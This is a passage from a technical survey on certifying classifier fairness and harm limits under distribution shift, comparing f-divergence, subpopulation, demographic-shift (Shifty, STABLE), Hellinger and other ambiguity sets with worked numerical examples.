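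The result also helps when searching for a model. A Wasserstein ball adds variables and constraints to the search, but an f-divergence set changes only the number on the right-hand side. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) concludes that, apart from computing ε′, a robust chance constraint is almost as easy to handle as an ordinary one. The ordinary problem can still be hard because it is usually non-convex.

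For rare harms, the stricter limit can be very low. With a chi-square set and a small ε, it is roughly ε²/ρ, as *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) shows in a slightly different convention. The table compares a KL radius of 0.05 with a chi-square radius of 0.1 because the two allow about the same change when the reweighting is mild.

| Limit over the set | Limit in training, KL | Limit in training, chi-square |
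|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.0025% | 0.084% |
| 0.1% | below 10⁻²³ % | 0.001% |

At a harm limit of 8%, the chi-square and KL sets impose similar requirements, but at 0.1% the KL set requires a harm rate too low for any sample to confirm. The chi-square divergence grows with the square of a large weight, while KL grows only slightly faster than in proportion to it, so a KL adversary can make a very rare harm thousands of times more common. Under total variation, the adversary can add ρ to any harm rate, so the stricter limit is ε − ρ, and no model can meet a limit below the radius. A developer who cares about rare, severe harms should therefore choose the divergence as carefully as the radius.

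### Subpopulations of a minimum size

A KL radius of 0.05 is hard to interpret in terms of real people. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) criticizes researchers for choosing such sets for mathematical convenience. It uses a set that is easier to interpret, containing every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the training population. This caps each person's weight at 1/α instead of limiting the average of a function of the weights.

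The worst case is the average loss among the worst-off share α, i.e. the conditional value-at-risk. It also has a dual with one variable:

sup E_Q[ψ] = inf over η of { η + E_P[max(ψ − η, 0)]/α }.

The best η is the smallest loss within the worst-off share. Developers can choose α from the groups they want to protect. For data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Alternatively, developers can set an acceptable loss and report the smallest α at which the model still meets it.

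This set is harsh when applied directly to yes-or-no harms. The worst-off 20% of people in the running example include all of the 3.6% who are harmed, so the worst-case harm rate is 3.6/20 = 18%, and the model meets its 8% limit only for subpopulations that make up at least 45% of people. But no real subgroup consists of people chosen because the model harmed them. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore let the adversary select people only by chosen attributes Z, such as age and race, and replace each person's loss with the average loss among people with the same Z. If Z is just the group, with harm rates of 2% and 10%, the worst-off 20% is group 1 and the worst-case harm rate is 10%. The model then meets the limit for subpopulations of 27% or more.

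This averaging makes the certificate depend on the choice of Z, so it no longer covers subgroups defined by attributes outside Z, though it still covers every combination of attributes in Z. In the warfarin data, the dosing model's errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. The averages must be estimated, since each person supplies only one outcome. Li, Namkoong and Xia fit a second model to predict the loss from Z, then correct for the first-order effect of its errors on the worst case.

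*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) used a chi-square set for the same goal, to limit the loss of groups whose membership was not recorded. A radius of 1/α − 1 is enough to include every subpopulation of share α, so a share of 20% needs a radius of 4. In the running example, this gives a bound of 41%, more than twice the 18% above. The paper notes that its bound tightens when losses vary much more between groups than within them. If every person's loss in the example were their group's average, 2% or 10%, the bound at the same radius would be exactly 10%.

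### Small groups and fairness gaps

Fairness gaps are harder to certify than overall harm rates. An acceptance rate is a ratio within one group, so an adversary can change it by reweighting only that group's members.

Suppose the groups' shares stay fixed and the adversary reweights only a group with share π. KL and chi-square both average over the whole population, so the total divergence is π times the divergence inside the group. If the total divergence is limited to ρ, the adversary can therefore reach a divergence of ρ/π inside the group. At ρ = 0.05, this effective radius is 0.06 for a group that makes up 80% of the population, 0.25 for a 20% group and 1 for a 5% group. Under KL, if the model accepts half of each group, the adversary can raise the acceptance rate to about 67% in the 80% group, 84% in the 20% group and 100% in the 5% group.

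If the group shares can change too, the adversary can create an even larger gap. Deleting every rejected member of the 5% group removes 2.5% of the population and opens a gap of 50 percentage points. The KL divergence is −log(0.975) = 0.025, half the allowed radius of 0.05. The full radius raised an overall harm rate from 1% to only 5.5%, so a radius that gives a useful safety certificate can give a worthless fairness certificate for a small minority.

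Ehyaei and colleagues' Wasserstein ball with finite q also weights its budget by group share, but moving people to the decision boundary still uses more of that budget the farther away they are. In an f-divergence set, reweighting anyone in a small group uses little of the budget, however clear the model's decision about them.

### Training against every reweighting

*Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to train classifiers that stay fair when the data is reweighted. In its motivating example, an existing method produced a classifier with a demographic parity gap of at most 0.02 on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, but the gap was at least 0.2 on a reweighted version of the data. The distributions of the individual features looked almost the same in both versions, so an auditor who compared the features one at a time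 would probably have missed the shift.

Mandal and colleagues' algorithm is a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary looks for the weights that make the current classifier most unfair. This problem is non-linear because the fairness gap divides by the groups' total weights. The algorithm therefore fixes those totals at guessed values, which makes the denominators constant, so a linear program can find the worst weights. It repeats this over a grid of possible totals and keeps the worst result. The learner then trains a new classifier with a penalty for the unfairness the adversary found. The final model picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds.

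In theory, the classifier must be fair under every possible weighting of the training sample, with no radius to limit the weights. This requirement is too strict, because an adversary can put all of group 0's weight on one accepted person and all of group 1's weight on one rejected person, which makes the gap 1. A deterministic classifier can avoid this only by giving everyone in the sample the same decision. Randomizing helps little, since any two people from different groups must still have acceptance probabilities within the tolerance ε of each other.

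The 2020 experiments by Mandal and colleagues tested a milder form of reweighting on four data sets of about 2,000 examples each. They kept the groups' proportions fixed and let each person's weight vary from its original value by a fraction of up to ε, which here measures the size of the reweighting. As ε grew, unfairness rose more slowly for their classifier than for three earlier fair methods on most of the data sets. Their classifier lost at most 5–10% in accuracy on the original distribution. They trained it with 5 or 10 rounds of the inner training game, whereas the theorem requires a number of rounds proportional to the sample size divided by the squared tolerance. The models were therefore not certified against every reweighting, which may be why they stayed accurate.

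The milder test also suggests a way to avoid the small-group problem. If everyone's weight must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and the group shares stay fixed, an acceptance rate of 50% can move only to 50% × (1 ± ε), whether the group is 5% of the population or 80%, because the adversary has no shared budget to concentrate on a minority. An upper limit alone, like the one on subpopulations of a minimum size, is not enough, because the adversary can still give people zero weight.

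Mandal and colleagues left sets with a bounded f-divergence to future work. Ehyaei and colleagues list eight papers from 2018 to 2025 that select or reweight training examples to reduce bias or noise, often against an f-divergence adversary. But reweighting during training does not by itself produce a certificate. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) trains a series of simple classifiers on weighted data and requires the weights to be balanced, for example by giving positive examples from each group similar total weight. The paper states that this constrains the training weights and formally guarantees nothing about the classifier's predictions.

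### People who are not in the data

If a model harms nobody in a sample of 1,000 people, every reweighting of that sample also has a harm rate of zero. A KL or chi-square set around P_N therefore certifies zero harm at any radius. This is the most serious case of the main objection to f-divergence sets, since the certificate can account only for harms that appear in the sample.

Defenders can reply that the set need not be centred on the sample. For a yes-or-no harm, a developer can compute an upper confidence bound on the harm rate in P, then apply the two-number calculation to that bound. With no harm among 1,000 people, the true rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, and at a KL radius of 0.05 the worst case is 3.3%. This certificate covers reweightings of the whole training population, including people the sample missed. The reply seems to me to resolve the problem of sampling error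 in this simple case.

Duchi and Namkoong also defend the sample-centred set. They prove that, with high probability, the worst case over reweighted samples plus a small correction bounds the average loss in P, even though the set does not contain P. However, their radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the result covers sampling error, but any protection against shift disappears as N grows.

Neither reply helps with people who could not have appeared in the training population. If the lender's new branches serve farmers and the old region had none, the new population's KL divergence from P is infinite. Total variation stays finite, but any newcomer in its set can be the worst case, even one whose income differs from a past applicant's by a dollar.

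Small changes in many features can also add up to a large divergence. Moving the mean of a normally distributed feature by s standard deviations produces a KL divergence of s²/2, and these divergences add across independent features. If 20 such features each move by 0.3 standard deviations, the total is 0.9, and at that radius a harm rate of 1% could rise to 33% in the worst case. The certificate would be the same even if the model ignored 19 of the 20 features.

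## Modelling the demographic change directly

Developers sometimes know a good deal about how a population will change. In the running example, they expect group 1's share to lie between 10% and 40%. If the harm rates stay at 10% in group 1 and 2% in the other group, the overall harm rate is 2% + π × 8%, where π is group 1's share. The worst case is 5.2%, at a share of 40%, so the model meets its 8% limit. This bound is tight because a population that the developers consider possible has exactly that harm rate.

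Developers who expect only the mix of groups to change can limit the adversary to choosing each group's share. It then cannot move people across the decision boundary, as a Wasserstein adversary can, or put more weight on the harmed people within each group, as an f-divergence adversary can. The bound can therefore stay informative where, as Taturyan and colleagues argue, a KL ball's cannot. A range of shares is also easier to discuss than a radius, since a lender can compare it with a census or a marketing plan.

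### What has to stay fixed

Let T be a recorded attribute whose proportions may change. The demographic shift assumption, as Giguere and colleagues use it for Shifty, is that for every value t

Pr_Q(X, Y, A | T = t) = Pr_P(X, Y, A | T = t),

while Pr_Q(T = t) can lie anywhere in a stated interval. As before, X, Y and A are a person's features, true label and protected group. T can be the same attribute as A or a different one.

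If T has only two values, the worst overall harm rate is at one end of the interval. With more values, the adversary starts every group at its minimum share, then assigns the rest of the population to groups in descending order of harm rate, filling each to its maximum before moving to the next.

The assumption is strong because it requires applicants from each group in the lender's new branches to have the same distribution of incomes and debts as before, and to repay as often. If a recession cuts incomes in group 1, the assumption fails and the 5.2% bound no longer applies.

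Developers can weaken the assumption by making T finer. If T combines sex, age and occupation, the data distribution only has to stay the same among people who match on all three. T can also include the label. The assumption then fixes the distribution of features among people with a given group and label, but allows a disease to become more common in one group than in another. A finer T requires more data. If 1,000 held-out people fall into 50 categories, each category contains 20 people on average, which is too few to estimate a harm rate of a few percent.

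### When the mix of groups matters

Equal opportunity and equalized odds, like demographic parity, compare rates calculated within each group, so a change in only the shares of men and women leaves the gaps between their rates unchanged. A developer who worries only about the gap between two groups, and expects only their shares to change, can use an ordinary certificate instead of a robust one.

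A demographic shift in an attribute other than the protected one can change the gap between protected groups as well as overall rates. Suppose a lender approves 60% of rural applicants and 40% of city applicants, whatever their group. Three quarters of city applicants belong to group 1, and three quarters of rural applicants belong to group 0. When 20% of applicants live in the city, the lender approves 58.5% of group 0 and 51.4% of group 1, a gap of 7 percentage points. If the city share rises to 50%, the gap grows to 10 points, even though the approval rates for rural and city applicants stay the same.

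At a city share of 80%, the gap returns to 7 points. With a tolerance of 8 points and an interval from 20% to 80%, the lender would meet the constraint at both ends and violate it in the middle. Checking only the extreme proportions is therefore not enough for fairness gaps.

### Shifty's safety test

Shifty splits its data as other Seldonian algorithms do, but its safety test has to bound the constraint's value in a population that supplied no data.

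Let ψ again be one person's contribution to the constraint. Shifty gives each person a weight that depends only on their value of T:

φ(t) = Pr_Q(T = t) / Pr_P(T = t).

If group 1 grows from 20% to 40% of the population, its members get weight 2 and members of group 0 get weight 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The mean of the weighted contributions in the training population is

E_P[φ(T)ψ] = Σ over t of Pr_P(T = t) · φ(t) · E_P[ψ | T = t] = Σ over t of Pr_Q(T = t) · E_P[ψ | T = t].

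The demographic shift assumption makes E_P[ψ | T = t] equal to E_Q[ψ | T = t], so the last sum is E_Q[ψ]. The weighted sample mean is therefore an unbiased estimate of the constraint's value at deployment, even though every observation comes from P. Each group in the deployment population must have nonzero probability in training, because otherwise φ would divide by zero.

For a rate within a protected group, the weight is the ratio of T's shares inside that group. The developers can calculate the new shares from the proposed proportions of T and the training data, as in the lender example.

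Shifty then allows for sampling error by adding (s/√n) · t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ to the mean of the weighted contributions from n held-out people. Here s is the standard deviation of those weighted contributions, t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, and δ is again the probability of failure. The resulting bound is approximate in the same way as a quasi-Seldonian one.

Suppose the held-out data contain 800 people from group 0, of whom the model harms 16, and 200 from group 1, of whom it harms 20. With δ = 0.05, the calculation gives:

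| Share of group 1 at deployment | Weight in group 0 | Weight in group 1 | Estimated harm rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | 0.5 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 40% | 0.75 | 2 | 5.2% | 6.7% |

The allowance for sampling error grows from 1.0 percentage points in the second row to 1.5 in the third, because the third row's estimate relies on 20 harmed people who each count twice.

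If the developers know the deployment proportions, Shifty computes this bound once. If they know only intervals, it searches numerically for the proportions that make the bound largest. The developers do not have to divide δ among the proportions in the search, because the true proportions are a single point in the intervals. The bound at that point holds with probability 1 − δ, and the largest bound is at least as high.

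Shifty returns the candidate if the largest bound is within the limit, and NSF otherwise. In the example the largest bound is 6.7%, so the model passes. It would also pass if the interval for group 1's share of the population ended anywhere up to about 51%. The model's true harm rate reaches the 8% limit only when group 1 makes up 75% of the population, so for intervals that end between 51% and 75%, Shifty would reject a safe model for lack of data.

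### Experiments with Shifty

In 2022 Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on two data sets. The first, Adult, contains US census records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The fairness constraints compared racial groups, while the simulated shift changed the proportions of men and women, which can make a previously fair model unfair. The second data set was the Brazilian student records that Thomas and colleagues used in 2019. On both data sets, Shifty's models stayed fair after the shift, unlike models from existing methods.

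Each experiment had 25 trials at δ = 0.05, which is too few to check the promised failure rate. An algorithm that fails 11% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 25 trials. To support a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, an experiment needs 59 trials without a failure. The derivation is therefore stronger evidence for the guarantee than the trials are. The trials are better at showing that the other methods fail, since 25 trials are enough to expose a high failure rate.

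In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) used 80 hours of computing to rerun the experiments with the original code, data sets and fairness definitions. Their results were close to the original ones, though they could not compare the two exactly because the original paper gives its results only as graphs. They confirmed that Shifty reliably keeps its fairness guarantee under demographic shift.

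Buchner and colleagues could not confirm a second claim, that with enough data Shifty is as accurate as other methods. Shifty and the other methods used different classifiers and optimizers, so a difference in accuracy could come from either. They also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper. In principle Shifty works with any kind of model, but the original implementation searched for candidates only with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. They point out that this choice takes time and computing power and requires larger data sets.

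A second team, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), was less successful. Their paper, *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, appeared in the same journal, ReScience C, which uses the prefix [¬Re] for failed replications. None of this affects the algebra behind the reweighting, but it is a reason to be careful with the published accuracy comparisons.

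### Holding the overall rate steady

A model can satisfy demographic parity without behaving as its users planned. If a lender budgets to approve 25% of applicants, a model that approves 15% of each group has no parity gap but falls short of the plan whatever the groups' shares. A model with a small gap can also drift from the plan as those shares change. Taturyan and colleagues designed their method, STABLE, to control both problems.

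STABLE starts from the line in the first section, Φ(π) = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀), which gives the overall rate of positive predictions. The slope, γ = r₁ − r₀, is the signed parity gap, so a model satisfies demographic parity exactly when the line is flat. STABLE keeps the line nearly flat and close to a target rate r*.

The developers choose the target and a distribution over shares, usually uniform from some minimum share to one minus that minimum. The constraint limits the mean squared distance from the target to κ²:

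E[(Φ(π) − r*)²] ≤ κ².

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the chosen distribution of shares. Because Φ is a straight line, the left-hand side equals

(Φ(μ) − r*)² + γ²σ².

The first term measures how far the rate at the average share is from the target, and the second measures the slope. Neither can exceed κ², so the rate at the average share is within κ of the target and the parity gap is at most κ/σ. For shares spread evenly between 10% and 90%, σ is 0.23, and κ = 0.01 limits the gap to 4.3 percentage points. A wider range of shares has a larger σ, so the same κ puts a tighter limit on the gap.

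To find a model, STABLE first draws K shares from the distribution and trains one classifier for each. It weights the training data with the same φ that Shifty uses, so each classifier suits a different mix of groups. It then looks for the best mixture. Let R_k be the error of classifier k on the sample, and let Φ_k(π_j) be its rate of positive predictions at share π_j, one of m shares at which STABLE checks the constraint. The mixture weights w_k solve

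minimize Σ over k of w_k R_k

subject to (1/m) Σ over j of (Σ over k of w_k Φ_k(π_j) − r*)² ≤ κ²,

with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1. This is a second-order cone program, which means that the objective is linear and the constraint limits the length of a vector that depends linearly on the weights. Standard software finds its optimum reliably. The objective is only an upper bound on the mixture's own loss, however, so the chosen mixture may be less accurate than the best one available.

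The list of classifiers also includes one that accepts everybody and one that rejects everybody. Mixing these two in the right proportion accepts each person with probability r*, which meets the target in every population. STABLE therefore always has a solution and, unlike Shifty, never needs to return NSF. In the worst case, though, that solution accepts applicants at random, without using any information about them.

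### A bound for every share at once

Taturyan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen mixture satisfies

|Φ(π) − r*| ≤ (κ + s_n + √s_m) · (1 + |π − μ|/σ)

for all shares in the range simultaneously. The term s_n allows for sampling error in n held-out observations and shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The term s_m arises because STABLE checks only m shares. It shrinks like m^(−3/2), faster than for purely random shares, because the method cuts the range into m equal slices and draws one share from each.

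For a uniform distribution of any width, the last factor is 1 in the middle of the range and 1 + √3, or about 2.7, at either end. If κ = 0.01 and we ignore the error terms, the overall rate stays within about 2.7 percentage points of the target for every share in the range. The proof bounds the level and the slope separately, although κ² limits them jointly. Bounding them together with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality reduces the factor at the ends from 2.7 to 2.

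In the published experiments, with m = 60 and shares from 2% to 98%, the error term √s_m alone is about 16 percentage points at 97.5% confidence, which makes the stated bound nearly useless. This is easy to fix because the developers chose the distribution of shares and so know μ and σ exactly. They can put the level and the slope directly into the constraint, which removes s_m and keeps the problem a second-order cone program.

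STABLE also has a version for equal opportunity, in which π is group 1's share among people with Y = 1. This version instead assumes that the overall frequency of each label and the features of people with a given group and label stay fixed, while the frequency of each label within a group can change. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and group 1 makes up 20% both of those who would repay and of those who would not. If group 1's share of those who would repay rises to 40% and its share of those who would not stays at 20%, its repayment rate goes from 50% to 67%, while group 0's falls to 43%. A developer who believes that only the mix of groups will change should not read this version's range of shares as a range of population proportions.

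### STABLE on Adult and COMPAS

On Adult and the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, Taturyan and colleagues compared STABLE with an unconstrained model, a model trained under fairness constraints, a method that adjusts a model's outputs after training, and Shifty. They trained each fair method at ten tolerances, from 0.005 to 0.15, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. To simulate deployment, they reweighted the test data to different group shares without retraining. They then measured the deployment gap, the largest distance between the overall rate and the target when the population consists entirely of one group. In the equal opportunity tests, this rate was the true positive rate.

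STABLE had the smallest deployment gap on both data sets, under both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The unconstrained model's rate changed a lot as the shares changed. Apart from Shifty, the two other fair methods sometimes had fairly flat lines, but far from the target. As a further check, the researchers kept STABLE's list of classifiers and replaced its constraint with a distributionally robust objective that has no target. The resulting line was almost flat, but it also missed the target.

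Some of this advantage comes from the measure. The deployment gap is the distance from a target that only STABLE received as an input, and the researchers also used the gap to choose STABLE's range of shares on validation data. The target was the unconstrained model's average prediction or, for equal opportunity, the average of its true positive rates in the two groups. A lender with no planned approval rate has little reason to care about the gap.

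The results on accuracy were mixed. On COMPAS, STABLE offered a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the constrained and adjusted models. On Adult under equal opportunity, all methods except Shifty were within half a percentage point of each other. On Adult under demographic parity, STABLE lost more accuracy than its competitors when the gap had to be small.

The loss on Adult would have been worse without the addition of 20 classifiers trained on data with some labels flipped. The 30 reweighted classifiers had similar slopes, none near zero, so the program could flatten the line only by giving more weight to the two constant classifiers, which made the mixture more like a lottery. The added classifiers widened the range of slopes and prevented this collapse.

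Shifty achieved small parity and equal opportunity gaps, but its accuracy on COMPAS stayed close to 50%, and on Adult it fell as much as 30 percentage points below that of the unconstrained model. These results strengthen the doubt that Buchner and colleagues raised about accuracy. One fit on Adult under demographic parity took a median of 178 seconds, compared with about 10 for STABLE. Shifty's deployment gap was at least as large as the unconstrained model's in every setting.

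They also leave out the runs in which Shifty returned NSF because it found no model it could certify. At some tolerances this happened for 5 of the 10 seeds, and a developer would have needed a fallback in those cases. The test was also an odd one for Shifty, because the simulated shift changed the shares of the same groups that the fairness constraint compares. Such a shift cannot widen the gap between those groups, so Shifty's extra caution was unnecessary. A fairer comparison would use the design of the 2022 experiments, in which race defines the constraint and the proportions of men and women change.

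## Combining a distance bound with structure

Suppose the lender in the running example expects the mix of groups to change, but also suspects that a recession will slightly raise the harm rate in both groups. A range of shares alone is too narrow for this, and a Kullback-Leibler ball may be too broad. Several methods between these two keep a distance bound and use what the developers know about the population to decide which parts can move or how far each can move.

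### Populations with equal base rates

Kang and colleagues divide the population by group and label, so two groups and two labels make four subpopulations, such as the members of group 1 who would repay. Under what they call sensitive shifting, only the sizes of the subpopulations change, while the distribution of features within each one stays the same. Under general shifting, those distributions can change too. In both cases the Hellinger distance H(P, Q) must be at most ρ.

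The certificate also assumes that the deployment population has equal base rates, meaning each label is equally common in every group. If 75% of group 0 would repay, then 75% of group 1 must as well. The certificate gives an upper bound on the model's average loss on any nearby population that meets this condition. It does not cover other populations, however close, and this usually rules out the training population.

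Kang and colleagues require equal base rates in Q because biased data collection often makes base rates unequal, and a model that has learned the bias should do badly in a population without it. Equal base rates also allow a model to satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds at the same time. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate is at most ε in every subpopulation of such a Q, both fairness gaps are at most ε. But the certificate bounds the average over all the subpopulations, and that average can be low even when a small subpopulation has a high error rate.

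### Dividing the distance among subpopulations

The squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus the overlap ∫√(p(z)q(z)) dz, where p and q are the densities of P and Q. The subpopulations are disjoint, so this integral is a sum with one term for each. Let subpopulation i have share p_i in P and q_i in Q, and let P_i and Q_i be the distributions inside it. Then

1 − H(P, Q)² = Σ over i of √(p_i q_i) · (1 − H(P_i, Q_i)²).

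Q lies within the radius exactly when the right-hand side is at least 1 − ρ². The radius therefore limits the combined effect of changes in subpopulation sizes and changes within subpopulations.

Under sensitive shifting nothing changes inside the subpopulations, so every H(P_i, Q_i) is zero. Equal base rates make group and label independent in Q, so the subpopulation with group a and label y has size s_a b_y, where s_a is the group's share and b_y is the label's. If E_ay is the average loss in that subpopulation, the worst case is the solution of

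maximize Σ over a, y of s_a b_y E_ay

subject to Σ over a, y of √(p_ay s_a b_y) ≥ 1 − ρ²,

with no share negative, the s_a adding up to 1, and the b_y adding up to 1. The answer is exact, because every allowed choice of shares describes a population in the set.

The set of allowed shares is convex, but the objective multiplies the unknowns s_a and b_y, so it can have several local maxima. Kang and colleagues also call the whole program convex, which would mean that any local maximum is the highest. A solver that stops at a lower one reports a worst case that is too low. With two groups, a developer can easily avoid this by scanning s_1 in small steps and allowing for the error between them, because the remaining problem is convex for any fixed s_1 and standard software can solve it reliably.

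In the running example, suppose that 75% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 would repay, and that the harm rates of 2% and 10% do not depend on the label. The nearest population with equal base rates is at a distance of 0.074, so at any smaller radius the set is empty and there is nothing to certify. At ρ = 0.1, group 1's share can rise from 20% to 27%, and the worst-case harm rate is 4.2%. Without the condition on base rates, the share could rise to 32% and the harm rate to 4.6%. The 4.2% bound therefore applies only to changes of proportions within the radius that make the base rates equal.

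### When the features change as well

Under general shifting, the adversary also chooses how far to move the distribution inside each subpopulation. Kang and colleagues bound the resulting loss using only its training mean, training variance and largest possible value. Many losses share the same mean and variance, so the bound is not always tight.

Optimizing over the shares and inner distances together is a non-convex problem, but after a change of variables, fixing the shares makes it convex in the distances. Kang and colleagues therefore divide the range of each unknown share into slices and solve one convex problem for every combination of slices. Within a slice, they round the shares in whichever direction raises the bound, which keeps the certificate valid but makes it looser. With two groups, two labels and slices of width 0.005, they solve 40,000 small problems. The calculation uses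 only each subpopulation's size and the mean and variance of its loss, so certifying a large neural network takes no more computation than certifying a small one.

### Tests on six data sets

In 2022 Kang and colleagues trained small neural networks on Adult, COMPAS and four other data sets, which cover patients' health, law students, crime in communities and German borrowers. For each data set, they generated 30,000 random populations with equal base rates and compared the model's loss on each population with the certified bound. The highest loss came close to the bound under sensitive shifting. The bound was looser under general shifting, which they attributed to the formula for the loss inside each subpopulation.

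That explanation does not fit their tests on classification error. For a yes-or-no error, the mean fixes the variance, and the formula gives the same answer as the exact two-number calculation for f-divergences. The gap must come from the grid or from the random populations. Kang and colleagues built those populations by mixing in people with altered features, without targeting the model's mistakes, so even 30,000 attempts could easily miss the worst case.

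Their results on Adult allow a check. The last column shows the two-number calculation applied to the model's error rate in training, which was 14.8%.

| Hellinger radius | Sensitive shifting | General shifting | Every population within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 27.4% | 26.1% |
| 0.2 | 24.3% | 41.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.3 | 29.7% | 55.9% | 53.7% |
| 0.4 | 34.9% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 82.8% | 80.8% |

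The last column covers populations with and without equal base rates, yet its bounds are lower than those for general shifting at every radius. On this data set, the more elaborate general-shifting method therefore gave a weaker bound for a smaller set. Grid rounding is the likely cause, perhaps along with some allowance for sampling error.

The sensitive-shifting column is far more informative. Sensitive shifting can only reweight the four subpopulations, so a worst case of 39.7% means that at least one of them had an error rate that high in training, well over twice the overall rate. Kang and colleagues also computed certificates for a hypothetical model with an error rate of 14.8% in all four subpopulations. Its sensitive-shifting certificate is 14.8% at every radius. Its general-shifting certificate at radius 0.1 is 26.6%, almost the same as the real model's 27.4%, so the general-shifting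 certificate barely reflects whether errors are spread evenly across subpopulations.

Kang and colleagues can also limit skew, the difference between the two groups' shares, and stricter limits gave them tighter bounds. In the running example with equal base rates, the worst case at radius 0.5 is a harm rate of 8.8%, with group 1 at 85% of the population. Limiting skew to 50 percentage points caps group 1 at 75% and lowers the worst case to 8.0%, which just meets the harm limit. At radius 0.1, the same skew limit changes nothing because group 1 cannot exceed 27% at that radius. A 40-point limit would leave the set empty, because it would require group 1 to be at least 30%.

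### A budget for each group

Under a shared radius, an adversary can concentrate the whole budget on a small group. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving each group g its own budget B_g, which limits how far the distribution inside that group can move. Developers can choose a distance measure that suits the problem.

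Let v(B) be the largest fairness gap that the budgets allow. If a small increase in group g's budget never raises v by more than L_g times that increase, then

gap in Q ≤ gap in P + Σ over g of L_g B_g.

This is a Lipschitz bound: it limits the total change by limiting the rate of change. It is useful only when someone can work out L_g, which Chen and colleagues do for demographic parity under label shift. Let t_g be the share of group g with Y = 1, and let β⁺_g and β⁻_g be the model's true and false positive rates in the group. The group's rate of positive predictions is

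β⁻_g + t_g(β⁺_g − β⁻_g).

Label shift does not change β⁺_g or β⁻_g, so if t_g changes by at most B_g, the rate changes by at most B_g|β⁺_g − β⁻_g|. With two groups, L_g is therefore |β⁺_g − β⁻_g|.

For the earlier hospital model, which flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, L_g is 0.7, so a change of 20 percentage points in one group's prevalence gives the same 14-point gap as before. If prevalence can change by 20 points in both groups, the bound is 28 points. The bound ignores the direction of each change, so it is loose when prevalence rises or falls in both groups together, and equal rises would open no gap. It is also larger for accurate models, whose true and false positive rates are far apart, than for a model that guesses at random, which has L_g = 0.

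For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues let B_g limit the variance of the weights that turn the group's old feature distribution into the new one. If β_g is the share of group g that the model accepts, then

parity gap in Q ≤ parity gap in P + Σ over g of √(β_g(1 − β_g)B_g).

The variance of the weights is the chi-square divergence, so this is the Cauchy-Schwarz bound for f-divergence sets applied inside each group. If the model accepts half of a group and B_g = 0.05, the group's acceptance rate can move by at most 11 percentage points, whatever the group's size. Demographic parity does not involve the true labels, so the bound holds under concept shift too, without the assumption that labels keep their relation to features.

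The bounds for label shift and covariate shift cannot simply be added when both occur, because a covariate shift can change the true and false positive rates, and the label-shift bound would then require the new rates, which nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues leave such compound shifts to future work, although the census data in their tests satisfied each assumption only approximately.

### Changing one mechanism

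Developers sometimes know which process will change. For example, a model that predicts disease may use whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and doctors at a new hospital may order tests more or less often. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe such a shift with a few parameters. They write the population's distribution as a product of conditional distributions, change the one for test ordering, and hold the others fixed.

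In a simulation by Thams and colleagues, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. The parameter δ is added to the log-odds of a test, so δ = −2 lowers these rates to 5% and 27%. A doctor can judge whether that is plausible. A less specific ambiguity set can produce absurd worst cases. When Thams and colleagues allowed any subpopulation of 20% within each kind of patient, doctors in the worst case tested every healthy patient and no sick ones.

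Each value of δ amounts to a reweighting of the training data. Large weights make the estimated loss noisy, and the search for the worst δ is not convex. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near δ = 0 by a quadratic:

loss at δ ≈ training loss + δᵀG + ½δᵀMδ.

G and M are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to δ, and we can compute both from training data. For example, if testing rates change uniformly, G is the average covariance between the model's loss and test ordering among patients of the same age and disease status. Maximizing a quadratic over the ball ‖δ‖ ≤ λ is a standard problem with fast solutions, even if the quadratic is not concave.

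In 2022 Thams and colleagues tried this on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic images of faces, with 31 parameters for changes in attributes such as baldness and lipstick. On average, the shifts they found cut accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. A direct search over the reweighted loss took about 200 times as long and found less harmful shifts, which left accuracy at 88.9%. The quadratic predicted an average accuracy of 86.3% for its own shifts, which was slightly too low, but its predictions could equally be too high elsewhere. They bound its error, but the bound depends on covariances in the shifted populations, which the developers would have to estimate or bound separately. The method is therefore better suited to stress tests than to robust certificates.

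### Small moves for all and large moves for a few

A Wasserstein ball with q = ∞ allows each person to move only a short distance. Real data can combine a slight drift in everyone's income with a few applicants who resemble nobody in the records. Lévy-Prokhorov sets allow both kinds of change. Q belongs to the set if some transport plan turns P into Q while moving at most a share ρ of the population further than ε.

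Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that the adversary can build any such Q in two steps: move everyone by up to ε, then move a share ρ of them anywhere. Setting ρ = 0 gives the q = ∞ Wasserstein ball, and setting ε = 0 gives the total variation set.

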